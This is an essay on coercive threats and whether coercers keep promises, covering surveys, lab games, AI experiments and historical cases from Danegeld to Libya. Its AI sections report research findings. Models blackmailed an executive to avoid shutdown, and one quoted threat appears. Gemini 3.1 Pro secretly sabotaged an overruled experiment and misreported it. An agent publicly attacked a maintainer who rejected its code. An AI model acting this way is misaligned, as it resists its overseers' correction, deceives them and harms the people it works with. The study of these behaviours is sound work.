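Answering as policy advisers, respondents used a five-point scale from 0 to 4 to rate how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely China was to contest the American presence later even if the United States gave way. A low second rating meant that they believed the assurance. They then chose whether to accept the demand, reject it but ask Japan to concede if any conflict arose, reject it but ask Japan to concede if more than 100 Americans died, or reject it at all costs.

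| What respondents read | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was the stronger side in the region | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its bargain with Vietnam | No change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

These are average differences in points on each scale. In a simulation that held respondents' other characteristics at their averages, the record of restraint made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues found no sign that such a record helped a strong China any more or less than a weak one.

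The effects are modest. Respondents' belief in the assurance averaged 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 when it had not, so five years of good conduct raised the average from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. Most of the variation between respondents had other causes.

Power helped the coercer in this case because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. The typical respondent thought China "as likely as not" to follow through, so the threat could still become much more believable. Cebul and colleagues accept that extra power might not help a coercer whose threat people already believe. A further analysis separated the two effects. Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to resist by weakening the promise, but it reduced their willingness by a larger amount by strengthening the threat. That analysis assumes that no unmeasured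 factor shaped both respondents' beliefs and their choices, but the researchers could not rule out such a factor.

The inequality in the first section implies that the gap between p, the chance of harm after refusal, and q, the chance of harm after compliance, is what matters. The survey's figures fit this surprisingly well. On its scales, a stronger China widened the gap by 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22, and a record of restraint widened it by 0.34, so the effect of a stronger China was about two-thirds as large. The ratio was similar for their effects on willingness to resist (0.18 against 0.29). When the researchers controlled for age, party and other characteristics, both ratios were about 0.8. Some of this agreement may be luck, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 and points on a rating scale are not probabilities.

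On average, respondents also put little trust in the promise, judging China about as likely to pressure American forces after a concession as after a refusal. Taken literally, this means that q was about equal to p and that conceding gained nothing. But the two questions had different time frames. "At a later date" could mean decades, and many people who expected calm for ten years might still have answered that trouble was likely.

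The survey also mixed the two ways of breaking a promise. It told respondents whether China had made renewed demands on Vietnam, but tested the assurance by asking whether the threatened harm would come anyway. Respondents evidently took restraint in making new demands as a sign of restraint in carrying out the harm, although a coercer can show one without the other.

Cebul and colleagues would have preferred to survey officials, but they are hard to recruit. They argue that the public is less inclined than officials to think several moves ahead, so an effect among the public probably exists among officials too. A subset of respondents who resembled policymakers gave similar results. But respondents lose nothing by misjudging a fictional China, and the islands in the story belong to an ally.

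The story also made China's record unusually easy to use, because respondents all read about an earlier bargain with the same coercer over a similar group of islands. But they had only that one episode to go on, which Cebul and colleagues regard as a hard test for a theory of reputation.

### When the coercer has already killed

China had not yet used force in that story. Many bargaining theorists expected that using force would help. Abrahms (2011) cites the political scientist David Lake's rule that the greater the violence threatened or inflicted, the more likely the target is to comply. Abrahms later tested part of this rule in the experiment behind his credibility paradox.

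Young's *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics* describes an experiment in which a national sample of American adults read about a group that had taken American hostages. The group promised to lay down its weapons if some of its members were released from prison. Some respondents read that the group had not hurt the hostages, and others that it had killed them.

Participants who read about the killings were 20 per cent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale. They were also 23 per cent more likely to believe the group would not disarm once it had what it wanted. Both versions contained the same demand and promise, so the killings alone caused the difference.

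Abrahms attributes the result to a bias that leads people to infer extreme ends from extreme means. His abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013), presents the finding as a psychological refinement of bargaining theory. But the inference need not be a mistake. Suppose half of all hostage-taking groups have extreme aims, and that extreme groups kill their hostages 60 per cent of the time and moderate groups 30 per cent. Someone who knows only that a group killed its hostages should then put the chance that it is extreme at two in three. Young similarly observes that many groups that use terrorism, such as al-Qaeda, do make far-reaching demands.

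The group has the same problem whether people reason well or badly, because its violence has made its promise less believable. Young's other objection is that the experiment used a single American sample, whose answers may reflect attitudes to terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The two reported results also concern beliefs, and people may refuse a group that has killed because they do not want to reward murder, even if they think it would disarm.

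Evidence from real hostage-takings is consistent with the experiment's result. The Jerusalem Post's *Does terrorism work* reports a study, co-authored by Abrahms, which found that killing civilians or captives significantly lowered the chance of a successful bargain. In real cases, though, a group may kill because the government has already refused. The experiment avoids this problem because respondents were randomly assigned to read about the killings or not.

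### Promises and extortion in laboratory games

In both surveys the coercer was a character in a story. Economists have also run games in which one person, playing for real money, can break a promise to another. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let one player either end the game with $5 each or leave the decision to a second player. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12.

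Without messages, fewer than half of the second players chose to share. When they could write to the first player beforehand, about two-thirds shared, although nothing forced them to keep their word. More of the first players also trusted them. Promises therefore helped even without enforcement, but about a third of the people who could send one still took the larger sum.

An earlier experiment is closer to the case of the official who raises the price of a licence after a business has opened. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson studied a game with the same problem, in which one player invests and then bargains with another over the proceeds. Promises by the other player and threats by the investor both reduced the problem, and the promises were more credible than the threats.

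These results may overstate how reliably coercers keep their promises. The people who made the promises had not threatened anyone, and laboratory volunteers are probably more honest than kidnappers. Someone who has just extorted money has shown a willingness to hurt others for gain, so the target has less reason to expect them to keep a promise.

Targets may also refuse for reasons unrelated to trust. In 2014 Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program with an extortionate strategy. The program rewarded cooperation but always kept most of the gain. People would have earned the most by cooperating fully, but they held back, which cost them money and cost the program more. A target that turns down a profitable bargain may therefore be punishing the coercer for unfair terms, and an observer who sees only the refusal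 cannot tell whether the target did so for that reason or because it doubted the coercer's promise.

### Blackmail messages from language models

In other experiments, the coercer has been a language model. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in June 2025, describes tests of 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, the model works as Alex, an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and has been told to serve American interests. It reads that the company has adopted a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will have it wiped at five o'clock and replaced by a model with opposite goals. It also learns from other emails that Kyle is having an affair.

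The experimenters closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board are out of reach, and that any successor to Kyle would agree with him. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model.

| Model | Runs with blackmail, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 |
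| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 | 79 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 |

The rates depend on the prompt's wording as well as the model. Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed Kyle in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

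At least one message had the full form of a coercive threat. Claude Opus 4 warned Kyle that his family and the board would receive details of the affair if he went ahead, then added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This promise of confidentiality is more explicit than many assurances that governments give.

Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote a different kind of message in an earlier demonstration. It told Kyle that it had information that could affect him personally, asked to talk in private before anyone took an irreversible step, and warned that events might otherwise become unpredictable. Its written reasoning shows that it aimed for a threat it could deny making. A threat this vague can hardly contain a promise, because it does not specify what Kyle must do to be safe. The blackmail rates include both kinds of message, so they do not measure how often models offered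 to stop.

Kyle would have some reason to believe the explicit promise. He could still order another wipe after cancelling this one, and if Alex exposed the affair anyway, the threat of exposure would no longer deter him from shutting it down. Each side holds something the other wants to protect, as in Schelling's exchange of hostages. This gives Kyle less protection against new demands. Alex promised to keep the secret in return for one cancelled wipe, and its message doesn't rule out asking for wider permissions the following week.

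The test ended when the model sent its message. Kyle never answered, so the test did not show whether Alex would have kept its word. Testing the promise would need a second round, in which Kyle cancels the wipe in some runs and refuses in others. Experimenters could measure q and p directly by counting how often the model exposes him in each case. They could also count how often it makes further demands. This would take many runs, because even if a model kept its promise in 100 out of 100 runs, the true rate of betrayal could still be as high as 3 per cent.

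In a variation of the scenario, the assurance came from a person instead of the model. Salib (2025) reports in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that some models blackmailed Kyle even after being told that their replacement would share their goals. In one such run, Claude Opus 4 noted Kyle's claim about the new model's priorities but reasoned that it "cannot be verified". AIs may similarly doubt developers' offers of payment.

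In another scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Salib reports that the models did so about 60 per cent of the time on average. Cancelling the alert is not coercion, because Kyle has no choice to make and neither he nor the model has to promise anything. Anthropic described this scenario as the more artificial one.

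The threat of replacement or a conflict of goals seems to have driven the blackmail, since no model blackmailed anyone when the experimenters removed both. This matters for the argument about open-ended aims because most models in the main scenario acted to keep what they had, and this security motive can also lead to repeated demands.

The scenario is much weaker evidence of how often such threats would occur in real use. Most managers of an AI system are not having an affair that the system can read about, and most systems have more than two options. Salib expects that many models would have tried persuasion first if the emails had not ruled it out.

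The models may also have recognised the scenario as a test. When Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether the situation was real before acting, Claude misbehaved more often in the runs where it said the situation was real. Salib takes this as a hint that models might behave worse outside the laboratory. However, the runs were grouped by Claude's own judgement, so something else about a run, such as how closely Claude had read the emails, could have affected both that judgement and its behaviour.

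### Later models and an incident outside the laboratory

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original test with later Claude models. Developers can train against a scenario once they know about it, so better results on it are only weak evidence about other situations. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models from six companies, and the failures they describe involve deception more than threats.

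In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment on another model, but the project lead overrules it. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly put zeros in place of the data the experiment depended on, so the training run finished normally but changed almost nothing. It then reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

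A promise to stop depends on the coercer honestly disclosing what it still holds. The model left the one fact its colleagues needed out of its report, but disclosed it when asked a specific question. This is mildly encouraging for people who might one day question an AI about a second copy of a weapon. But this was a single conversation, and the model, unlike a coercer with a hidden weapon, faced no obvious penalty for confessing.

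Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Many models intervened openly, for example by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, including Gemini.

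Gemini's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Gemini hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion mattered.

A case from real use looks more like coercion. An autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions and tools, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program library for drawing graphs. Lynch and colleagues report that after a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to push him into reversing his decision.

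In this case the harm came before any bargain. Accepting the code could not have undone the damage to the maintainer's reputation, because people had already been able to read and copy the attack. At best he would have avoided further attacks, and he had little reason to think that an agent that responded to one rejection this way would accept the next calmly. Maintainers also deal with many contributors, so giving in could have encouraged other agents, or their owners, to try the same method.

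This unscripted incident is valuable evidence that an agent can apply this kind of pressure without an experimenter arranging the choices. But one incident is not enough to estimate how common such behaviour is. The agent's conduct is also weak evidence of its aims, since an agent's owner can shape its personality and instructions.

### Models that run past their targets

The argument about open-ended aims concerns coercers that always want more. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can stop once they have enough. They ran each of their simple 100-step text games ten times with each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

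In one game, a model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step it chose how much to consume and then read its score, which fell if the quantity was too high or too low. Both models managed this well in most runs, but they often failed in a second version that had two independent quantities, each with its own target.

In one of GPT-4o mini's failures, the second quantity was 287 units above its target by step 28. The model still added 15 units at step 31, then 20, then 25, and it kept raising the amount with few interruptions until it was adding 325 units at a time. The quantity ended almost 11,000 units above the target. The random changes never exceeded 7 units in the steps the paper prints, so chance cannot explain the excess.

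Other failures were less dramatic. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding a few units to one of them at almost every step and finished with it 227 above its target. Models that began to overshoot usually did not recover, though some runs went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), an updated account of the same experiments, reports that the models sometimes neglected the other quantity as well.

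Another game rewarded the models for collecting two goods, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. The best plan was to split a fixed budget of 10 units per step between them. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began that way but spent all 10 units on the first good from step 11, ending with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance mattered helped considerably, but failures still occurred.

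These runs are doubtful evidence of a hidden appetite for more, at least in the games with targets, because each extra unit above the target lowered the score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the model may tend to fall back on maximising whatever is in front of it or to copy its own recent actions. The steady rise from 15 to 325 in steps of 5 looks more like the continuation of a number pattern than the pursuit of a goal.

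An AI that means to stop at a limit but drifts past it would break its promise unintentionally. The cause may matter less to the target of the threat than the effect, but it changes the remedy. Paying such an AI enough to satisfy it would not help, while short tasks or regular reminders of the limit might. Developers who hope to train AIs to be content with modest rewards would also have to check that the AIs' behaviour stays bounded over long periods, as their preferences are supposed to be.

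These games differ greatly from extortion, because the model had no opponent and no promise to keep, and nobody else lost anything when it consumed too much. The two models were small and inexpensive by the standards of 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models also only read about the scoring rule during the game, and training a model on a score of that shape might produce a different result.

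Longer and more realistic tasks have produced related failures. In Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), models managed a simulated stock portfolio with a set goal, then faced competing objectives or spent a long time on an intermediate goal. Every model drifted from its original goal to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could hold to it over texts of up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) extends the tests to newer models and concludes that pressure from the surrounding text can undermine an agent's goals.

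The models in the trading test rarely bought shares that conflicted with their goal, but they often failed to sell the ones they already had. If an AI that had gathered weapons or money as a means to something else showed the same tendency, its promise would be most at risk when it had to give them up. The experiment does not test this, because selling a share in a simulation is easy and nobody was waiting for the model to do it.

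### Honest messages and changed plans

A model can make a promise that matches its current plans and still break it later. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Nothing enforces their agreements. Meta designed Cicero to send messages that matched the moves it was planning at the time, and described it as largely honest.

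Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea. It told England that it would defend England against anyone who moved there, then told Germany that it was ready.

Even if all of Cicero's messages had matched its plans when it sent them, it could have changed those plans before the next move. An accurate statement of a present intention does not bind the sender, so training a model to be truthful would not by itself solve the commitment problem. However, the game Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so a player's conduct in it is poor evidence of how that player would behave elsewhere.

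A test closer to the coercer's commitment problem would let models negotiate, act and meet again. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs* (2026) describes a game with some of these features. Language models compete for resources that they can spend on attacking or defending against their neighbours, but they all lose if their activity destroys the environment. Each player therefore gains if the others hold back, but is tempted not to do the same. The paper cites other work suggesting that deception matters more over many rounds, as players' statements can be compared with what they do. It uses a game because watching autonomous models run a real system of this kind would be impractical and potentially unsafe.

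## The record of threats between states

Governments threaten one another over far higher stakes than a laboratory can offer. Most of the threats researchers have counted did not get the coercer all it asked for. Pauly collects three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 per cent. In another count, stronger coercers in general achieved their aims 36 per cent of the time.

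The counts differ partly because researchers disagree about which threats worked. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain found that American threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. She argued that the United States had become able to fight wars with so little sacrifice that threatening one no longer showed determination. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* disputes three of the Cold War cases she counted as successes.

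Three of the successes counted among the 11 Cold War cases are doubtful. The first is a nuclear warning that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly sent to China in 1953 through the Indian prime minister, who denied passing it on. The second is the sending of warships to the Mediterranean in 1970, after Syrian tanks had entered Jordan. Sechser thinks that breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. The third is the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, after which Hanoi signed almost the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier. If these three cases are not counted as successes, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, and the contrast with later years disappears.

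### Counting threats from 1918 to 2001

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) has a much larger sample of 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused.

His rules for which threats to include affect the results. He left out the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to American troops to stay out of North Korea, because they had not yet entered it. He also left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebel groups, threats without a clear demand, and demands that a rival accept the loss of something the coercer had already seized. He kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, because targets had to judge them without hindsight.

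A threat counts as a success only if the target met the main part of the demand. The 1990 threat against Iraq therefore counts as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait, even though an American-led army later drove it out.

| Kind of threat | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Coercer spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
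| Coercer did not spend more | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Coercer had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Coercer mobilised troops or held manoeuvres | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Coercers that outspent their targets did worse than those that did not, which is hard to explain if success depends only on the threat. The result fits Pauly's theory that a coercer's power makes its promise to stop less credible. It also fits Sechser's 2010 model, in which targets resist to protect their reputations. Strong states may instead do worse because they ask for more, as Sechser argues elsewhere.

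Threats with a show of force succeeded four times as often as threats without one. If mobilising troops weakened the coercer's promise of restraint as much as it strengthened the threat, it should have made little difference to the success rate. However, coercers may mobilise mainly when they care most about the outcome, so the troops themselves need not have caused the compliance.

None of these rates measures whether coercers kept their promises. Sechser records whether the target complied and whether the coercer later took what it wanted by force, but counts a new demand with a new threat as a new episode. A target that gives way to the same coercer three times therefore counts as three successes, even if each new demand breaks the promise implied by the one before. China was the target 24 times, more than any other state, mainly because of Japan's demands in the 1930s.

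### Threats that nobody needed to make

States choose when to threaten, and this distorts any comparison of success rates. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes. In 60, the other side gives way without being threatened because it can see that it would lose. The strong state makes threats in the other 40 and succeeds in 12. Its recorded success rate is 30 per cent, although it got its way in 72 disputes.

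Suppose that a weaker state also has 100 disputes, and the other side gives way without a threat in only 10. The weaker state makes threats in the 20 most promising of the rest and succeeds in 12. Its recorded success rate is 60 per cent, but it got its way in only 22 disputes. These invented figures produce a gap like the one in Sechser's data even if targets trust the two states equally.

Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies reach misleading conclusions about nuclear compellence mainly because they neglect this selection. The six successes out of 33 for coercers with a nuclear advantage may therefore be a poor measure of how much nuclear weapons help.

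Selection also complicates Sechser's 2018 test of whether targets yield more readily when they expect no further challenge. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* finds that coercers succeeded more often when their ability to challenge the target again was limited. Such coercers may also ask for less or choose their disputes more carefully, and either would raise their success rate.

The test also infers the target leaders' fear of later demands from the coercer's circumstances instead of observing it. Governments rarely publish such fears during a crisis. Where archives or memoirs reveal them, individual cases can show what the target expected and what the coercer did after the target complied.

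### Payments to Viking fleets

The payments that King Æthelred II of England made to Viking fleets, later called Danegeld, have become a byword for buying off a coercer that always comes back. The main source for the sums is the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, a set of yearly records that survives in several versions.

| Year | Sum in the Chronicle |
|---|---|
| 991 | £10,000 |
| 994 | £16,000 |
| 1002 | £24,000 |
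| 1007 | £36,000 (£30,000 in some versions) |
| 1012 | £48,000 |
| 1018 | £72,000, plus £10,500 from London |

The last payment went to the army of Cnut, the Danish prince who had already conquered England, so it was more like a tax than a bribe to leave.

Historians disagree about the amounts. The chronicler wrote these entries after the conquest and had reason to make Æthelred's policy look ruinous. The sums also rise suspiciously neatly, by exactly half from 16,000 to 24,000 and again from 24,000 to 36,000. In a debate in the *English Historical Review* in 1989 and 1990, John Gillingham argued that the larger figures were implausible, while M. K. Lawson defended them. Scandinavian hoards contain many English pennies from the period, but trade and soldiers' wages could account for some of them.

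The Chronicle may exaggerate the sums, but it describes repeated payments to fleets that kept coming. The fleets did not all have the same leaders, however. The attackers of 994 included the Norwegian Olaf Tryggvason and, according to the Chronicle, King Swein of Denmark. After Æthelred paid the fleet, Olaf visited him at Andover, where the king sponsored him at his confirmation and gave him gifts. Olaf promised never to return to England as an enemy, and the Chronicle says he kept his word.

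The ceremony may have helped, but Olaf also had a better prospect in Norway. He soon left to claim its throne, for which the English silver was useful, and he died in battle in about 1000. Paying one leader did not bind the others, so the English faced several coercers who could each punish them independently.

In November 1002, a few months after the third large payment, Æthelred ordered the killing of Danes living in England, which gave Swein a new reason to attack. Swein returned with a fleet the next year. The Chronicle does not show whether he would have stayed away without the killings, so his return is weak evidence that payment itself brought him back.

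The payment of 1012 had yet another result. The Danes had already murdered the archbishop of Canterbury, whom they were holding for ransom. Most of the fleet dispersed after receiving the tribute, but 45 ships entered Æthelred's service in return for food and clothing. These regular provisions gave the crews a stake in the kingdom's survival, as Olson's theory would predict, and their leader, Thorkell, defended England against Swein. But Swein, an outsider to the arrangement, still conquered most of England in 1013.

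### Munich and Prague

The Munich agreement of September 1938 gave Germany the Sudetenland and added international guarantees to Hitler's promise that he would demand no more territory in Europe. Britain and France promised to protect the rest of Czechoslovakia against unprovoked attack, and Germany and Italy agreed to join them once the Polish and Hungarian claims on Czechoslovak land were settled.

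The British and French guarantee of Czechoslovakia's new borders, offered with the Munich Agreement of 1938, was not very credible. The two countries had just shown that they would not fight for Czechoslovakia while it still had its border fortifications, and they had less reason to fight for a weaker state. Within a month of the agreement, Hitler ordered his army to prepare to occupy the rest of the country.

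On 14 March 1939 Slovak leaders declared independence with German encouragement. That night the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, went to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed away his country's independence, and German troops marched in hours later. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that Britain's guarantee of Czechoslovakia's borders no longer applied because the state had already broken up from within.

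Germany did not carry out its threat to bomb Prague after the target complied. It broke the bargain by renewing its demands, which the first concession had made much harder to resist. Pauly therefore classes the case as a traditional commitment problem.

The strength of the German threat and the loss of allies are enough to explain why Czechoslovakia complied in 1938. Britain and France had told its government that it would have to fight alone if it refused their terms. Trust in Hitler's promise adds little to this explanation, so the case is better described as a concession gamble than as a success for assurance.

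### A promise kept over Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and demanded their removal. President John F. Kennedy offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed the missiles under United Nations supervision. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that American forces would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not. He added that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months, provided that Moscow kept this part of the deal secret.

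On 28 October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. Washington then insisted that its demand also covered Soviet bombers there, and it kept the blockade in place until he agreed to withdraw those too. Khrushchev faced the problem that Thomas Schelling described, in which a target cannot easily tell a new demand from the unfinished part of the old one.

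After that the United States largely stopped. It removed its missiles from Turkey by the end of April 1963, and although it resumed sabotage in Cuba that year, it kept its main promise, not to invade. It did so even though the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors, which gave Washington an excuse to say its condition had not been met. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft could photograph them.

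The American promise was more believable than most because the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons elsewhere, the missiles were large enough to count, and giving them up did not leave Moscow defenceless. The case therefore fits Pauly's view that threats between powers of similar strength are more reassuring. But the secret concession over Turkey was also an inducement, and American forces were far stronger around Cuba, so it is unclear from this case how much each factor mattered.

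### Iraq under sanctions

Pauly's evidence comes mainly from four states under pressure over their nuclear programmes. He chose these cases from at least 21 occasions on which governments threatened sanctions or force over nuclear proliferation. He finds that South Africa's leaders expected no relief from giving up their weapons, because foreign sanctions also punished apartheid. They later dismantled the arsenal to keep it from a Black-majority government.

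The target's private views are best documented in the case of Iraq, because American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings after the 2003 invasion. UN Security Council Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also provided for sanctions to end once inspectors had verified that Iraq had disarmed.

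In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with many of the records that could have proved it. In a meeting that August, Saddam complained that he had given his enemies everything and they had not given him "even a piece of bread." In 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of immediate sanctions relief, which did not come.

The coalition was also divided. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance by lifting some sanctions, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but Washington held the coalition together and he backed down.

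Pauly tests his claim that shared knowledge makes it safer to confess on the case of Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who defected in August 1995. Kamil had run the weapons programmes, and Iraqi officials had to assume that he would tell the UN everything. Within two weeks they had moved boxes of documents to Kamil's chicken farm and steered inspectors towards them. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

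Pauly explains Iraq's admissions by arguing that it no longer risked revealing anything new. A simpler explanation is that Iraq confessed whenever lying had stopped working. Both explanations predict the same admissions, but the recordings support Pauly's account of why Iraqi leaders held back. Before his defection, Kamil had advised Saddam not to reveal the extent of the biological weapons work.

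The disclosures hurt Iraq because they included weapons work that the UN had not suspected, and Western officials took them as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. By then Saddam had told his advisers that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official American policy. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors that August, and American and British aircraft bombed it in December.

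The Iraqi case strongly supports Pauly up to about 1998. Iraqi leaders recognised that the sanctions and the threat of bombing were real, but defied them because they saw no way to make them stop. After that, as Pauly accepts, the size of the demand explains refusal equally well, because a ruler gains nothing by complying if compliance means giving up power.

Pauly counts the final crisis as a test that his theory fails. Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely but any promise to hold back looked especially weak. A stronger threat explains Saddam's decision better. His compliance did not prevent the invasion. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq, but had said privately that American forces would go in even if he left.

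### Libya's disarmament and the 2011 intervention

Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, watched what happened to Iraq while he negotiated over his own weapons. His son contacted British intelligence early in 2003, and secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March, just before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi feared that admitting to the weapons would be a trap. According to his foreign minister, he said, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

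The two governments had already separated some of their demands. Since 1998 the UN sanctions had concerned the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions also covered Libya's weapons programmes. Libya could therefore settle the Lockerbie dispute and get some sanctions relief before it conceded anything on weapons. During the weapons talks, the CIA and its British counterpart kept out Israel, most of the State Department and hard-line American officials, any of whom might have obstructed a deal.

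In October 2003 the United States and Britain intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. They told Libya's intelligence chief about the seizure privately instead of announcing it. Libya let in a team of experts within two weeks but still concealed much of its nuclear work. In November the CIA confronted Libyan officials with a recording of one of their colleagues discussing the programme with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network had supplied it. At the experts' next visit, Libya handed over designs for a nuclear warhead.

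Qaddafi hesitated again when American troops captured Saddam on 14 December. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned him and promised that Britain and the United States would respond positively if he gave up the programme. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

Pauly's chronology undermines Vice President Dick Cheney's later claim that the deal resulted from the Iraq War. Cheney pointed out that Libya's announcement came only five days after Saddam's capture. But Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its programme before the capture, which nearly stopped the deal because it made Qaddafi fear the same fate. Still, the invasion may have helped keep Qaddafi negotiating, and Pauly accepts that Qaddafi would not have conceded without a credible threat.

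Inducements and the long effect of sanctions also explain a good deal of Libya's decision. Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak, a quarter of its workforce was unemployed, and a deal offered a way back to normal trade. The interception showed Libya that hiding the programme had become difficult, and it made the programme less valuable by exposing its supplier. By keeping quiet about the seizure, the coercers also showed that they were not looking for a pretext to attack. Qaddafi's son said that this had reassured his father, although the son had reason to attribute the decision to trust rather than fear.

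The promise held at first. By mid-2006 the United States had restored full diplomatic relations with Libya and removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in which each pledged not to use force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence.

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and other countries began air strikes after Qaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising. Rebels killed him that October. Pauly regards the intervention as a breach of the 2003 assurance. Defenders of the intervention could answer that the strikes concerned Qaddafi's treatment of his own people, and that the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians. This distinction offers little comfort to a ruler deciding whether to disarm, because states that had promised Qaddafi safety helped to overthrow him.

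Memoirs by the American participants suggest that the earlier bargain hardly came up in the White House. President Barack Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. His officials seem to have broken the promise more through forgetfulness than by deliberate choice. A target therefore has to consider whether the coercer's successors will remember the bargain during a different crisis.

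It is less clear that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Qaddafi. Libya had no bomb in 2003, and its scientists struggled with the equipment they had bought. Its leaders believed they were a few years from a weapon, but Libya had been trying to get one since 1970.

### How North Korea uses the Libyan case

In March 2011, days after the air strikes on Libya began, a North Korean Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media cited Saddam and Qaddafi as rulers who had met their end after giving up their nuclear programmes.

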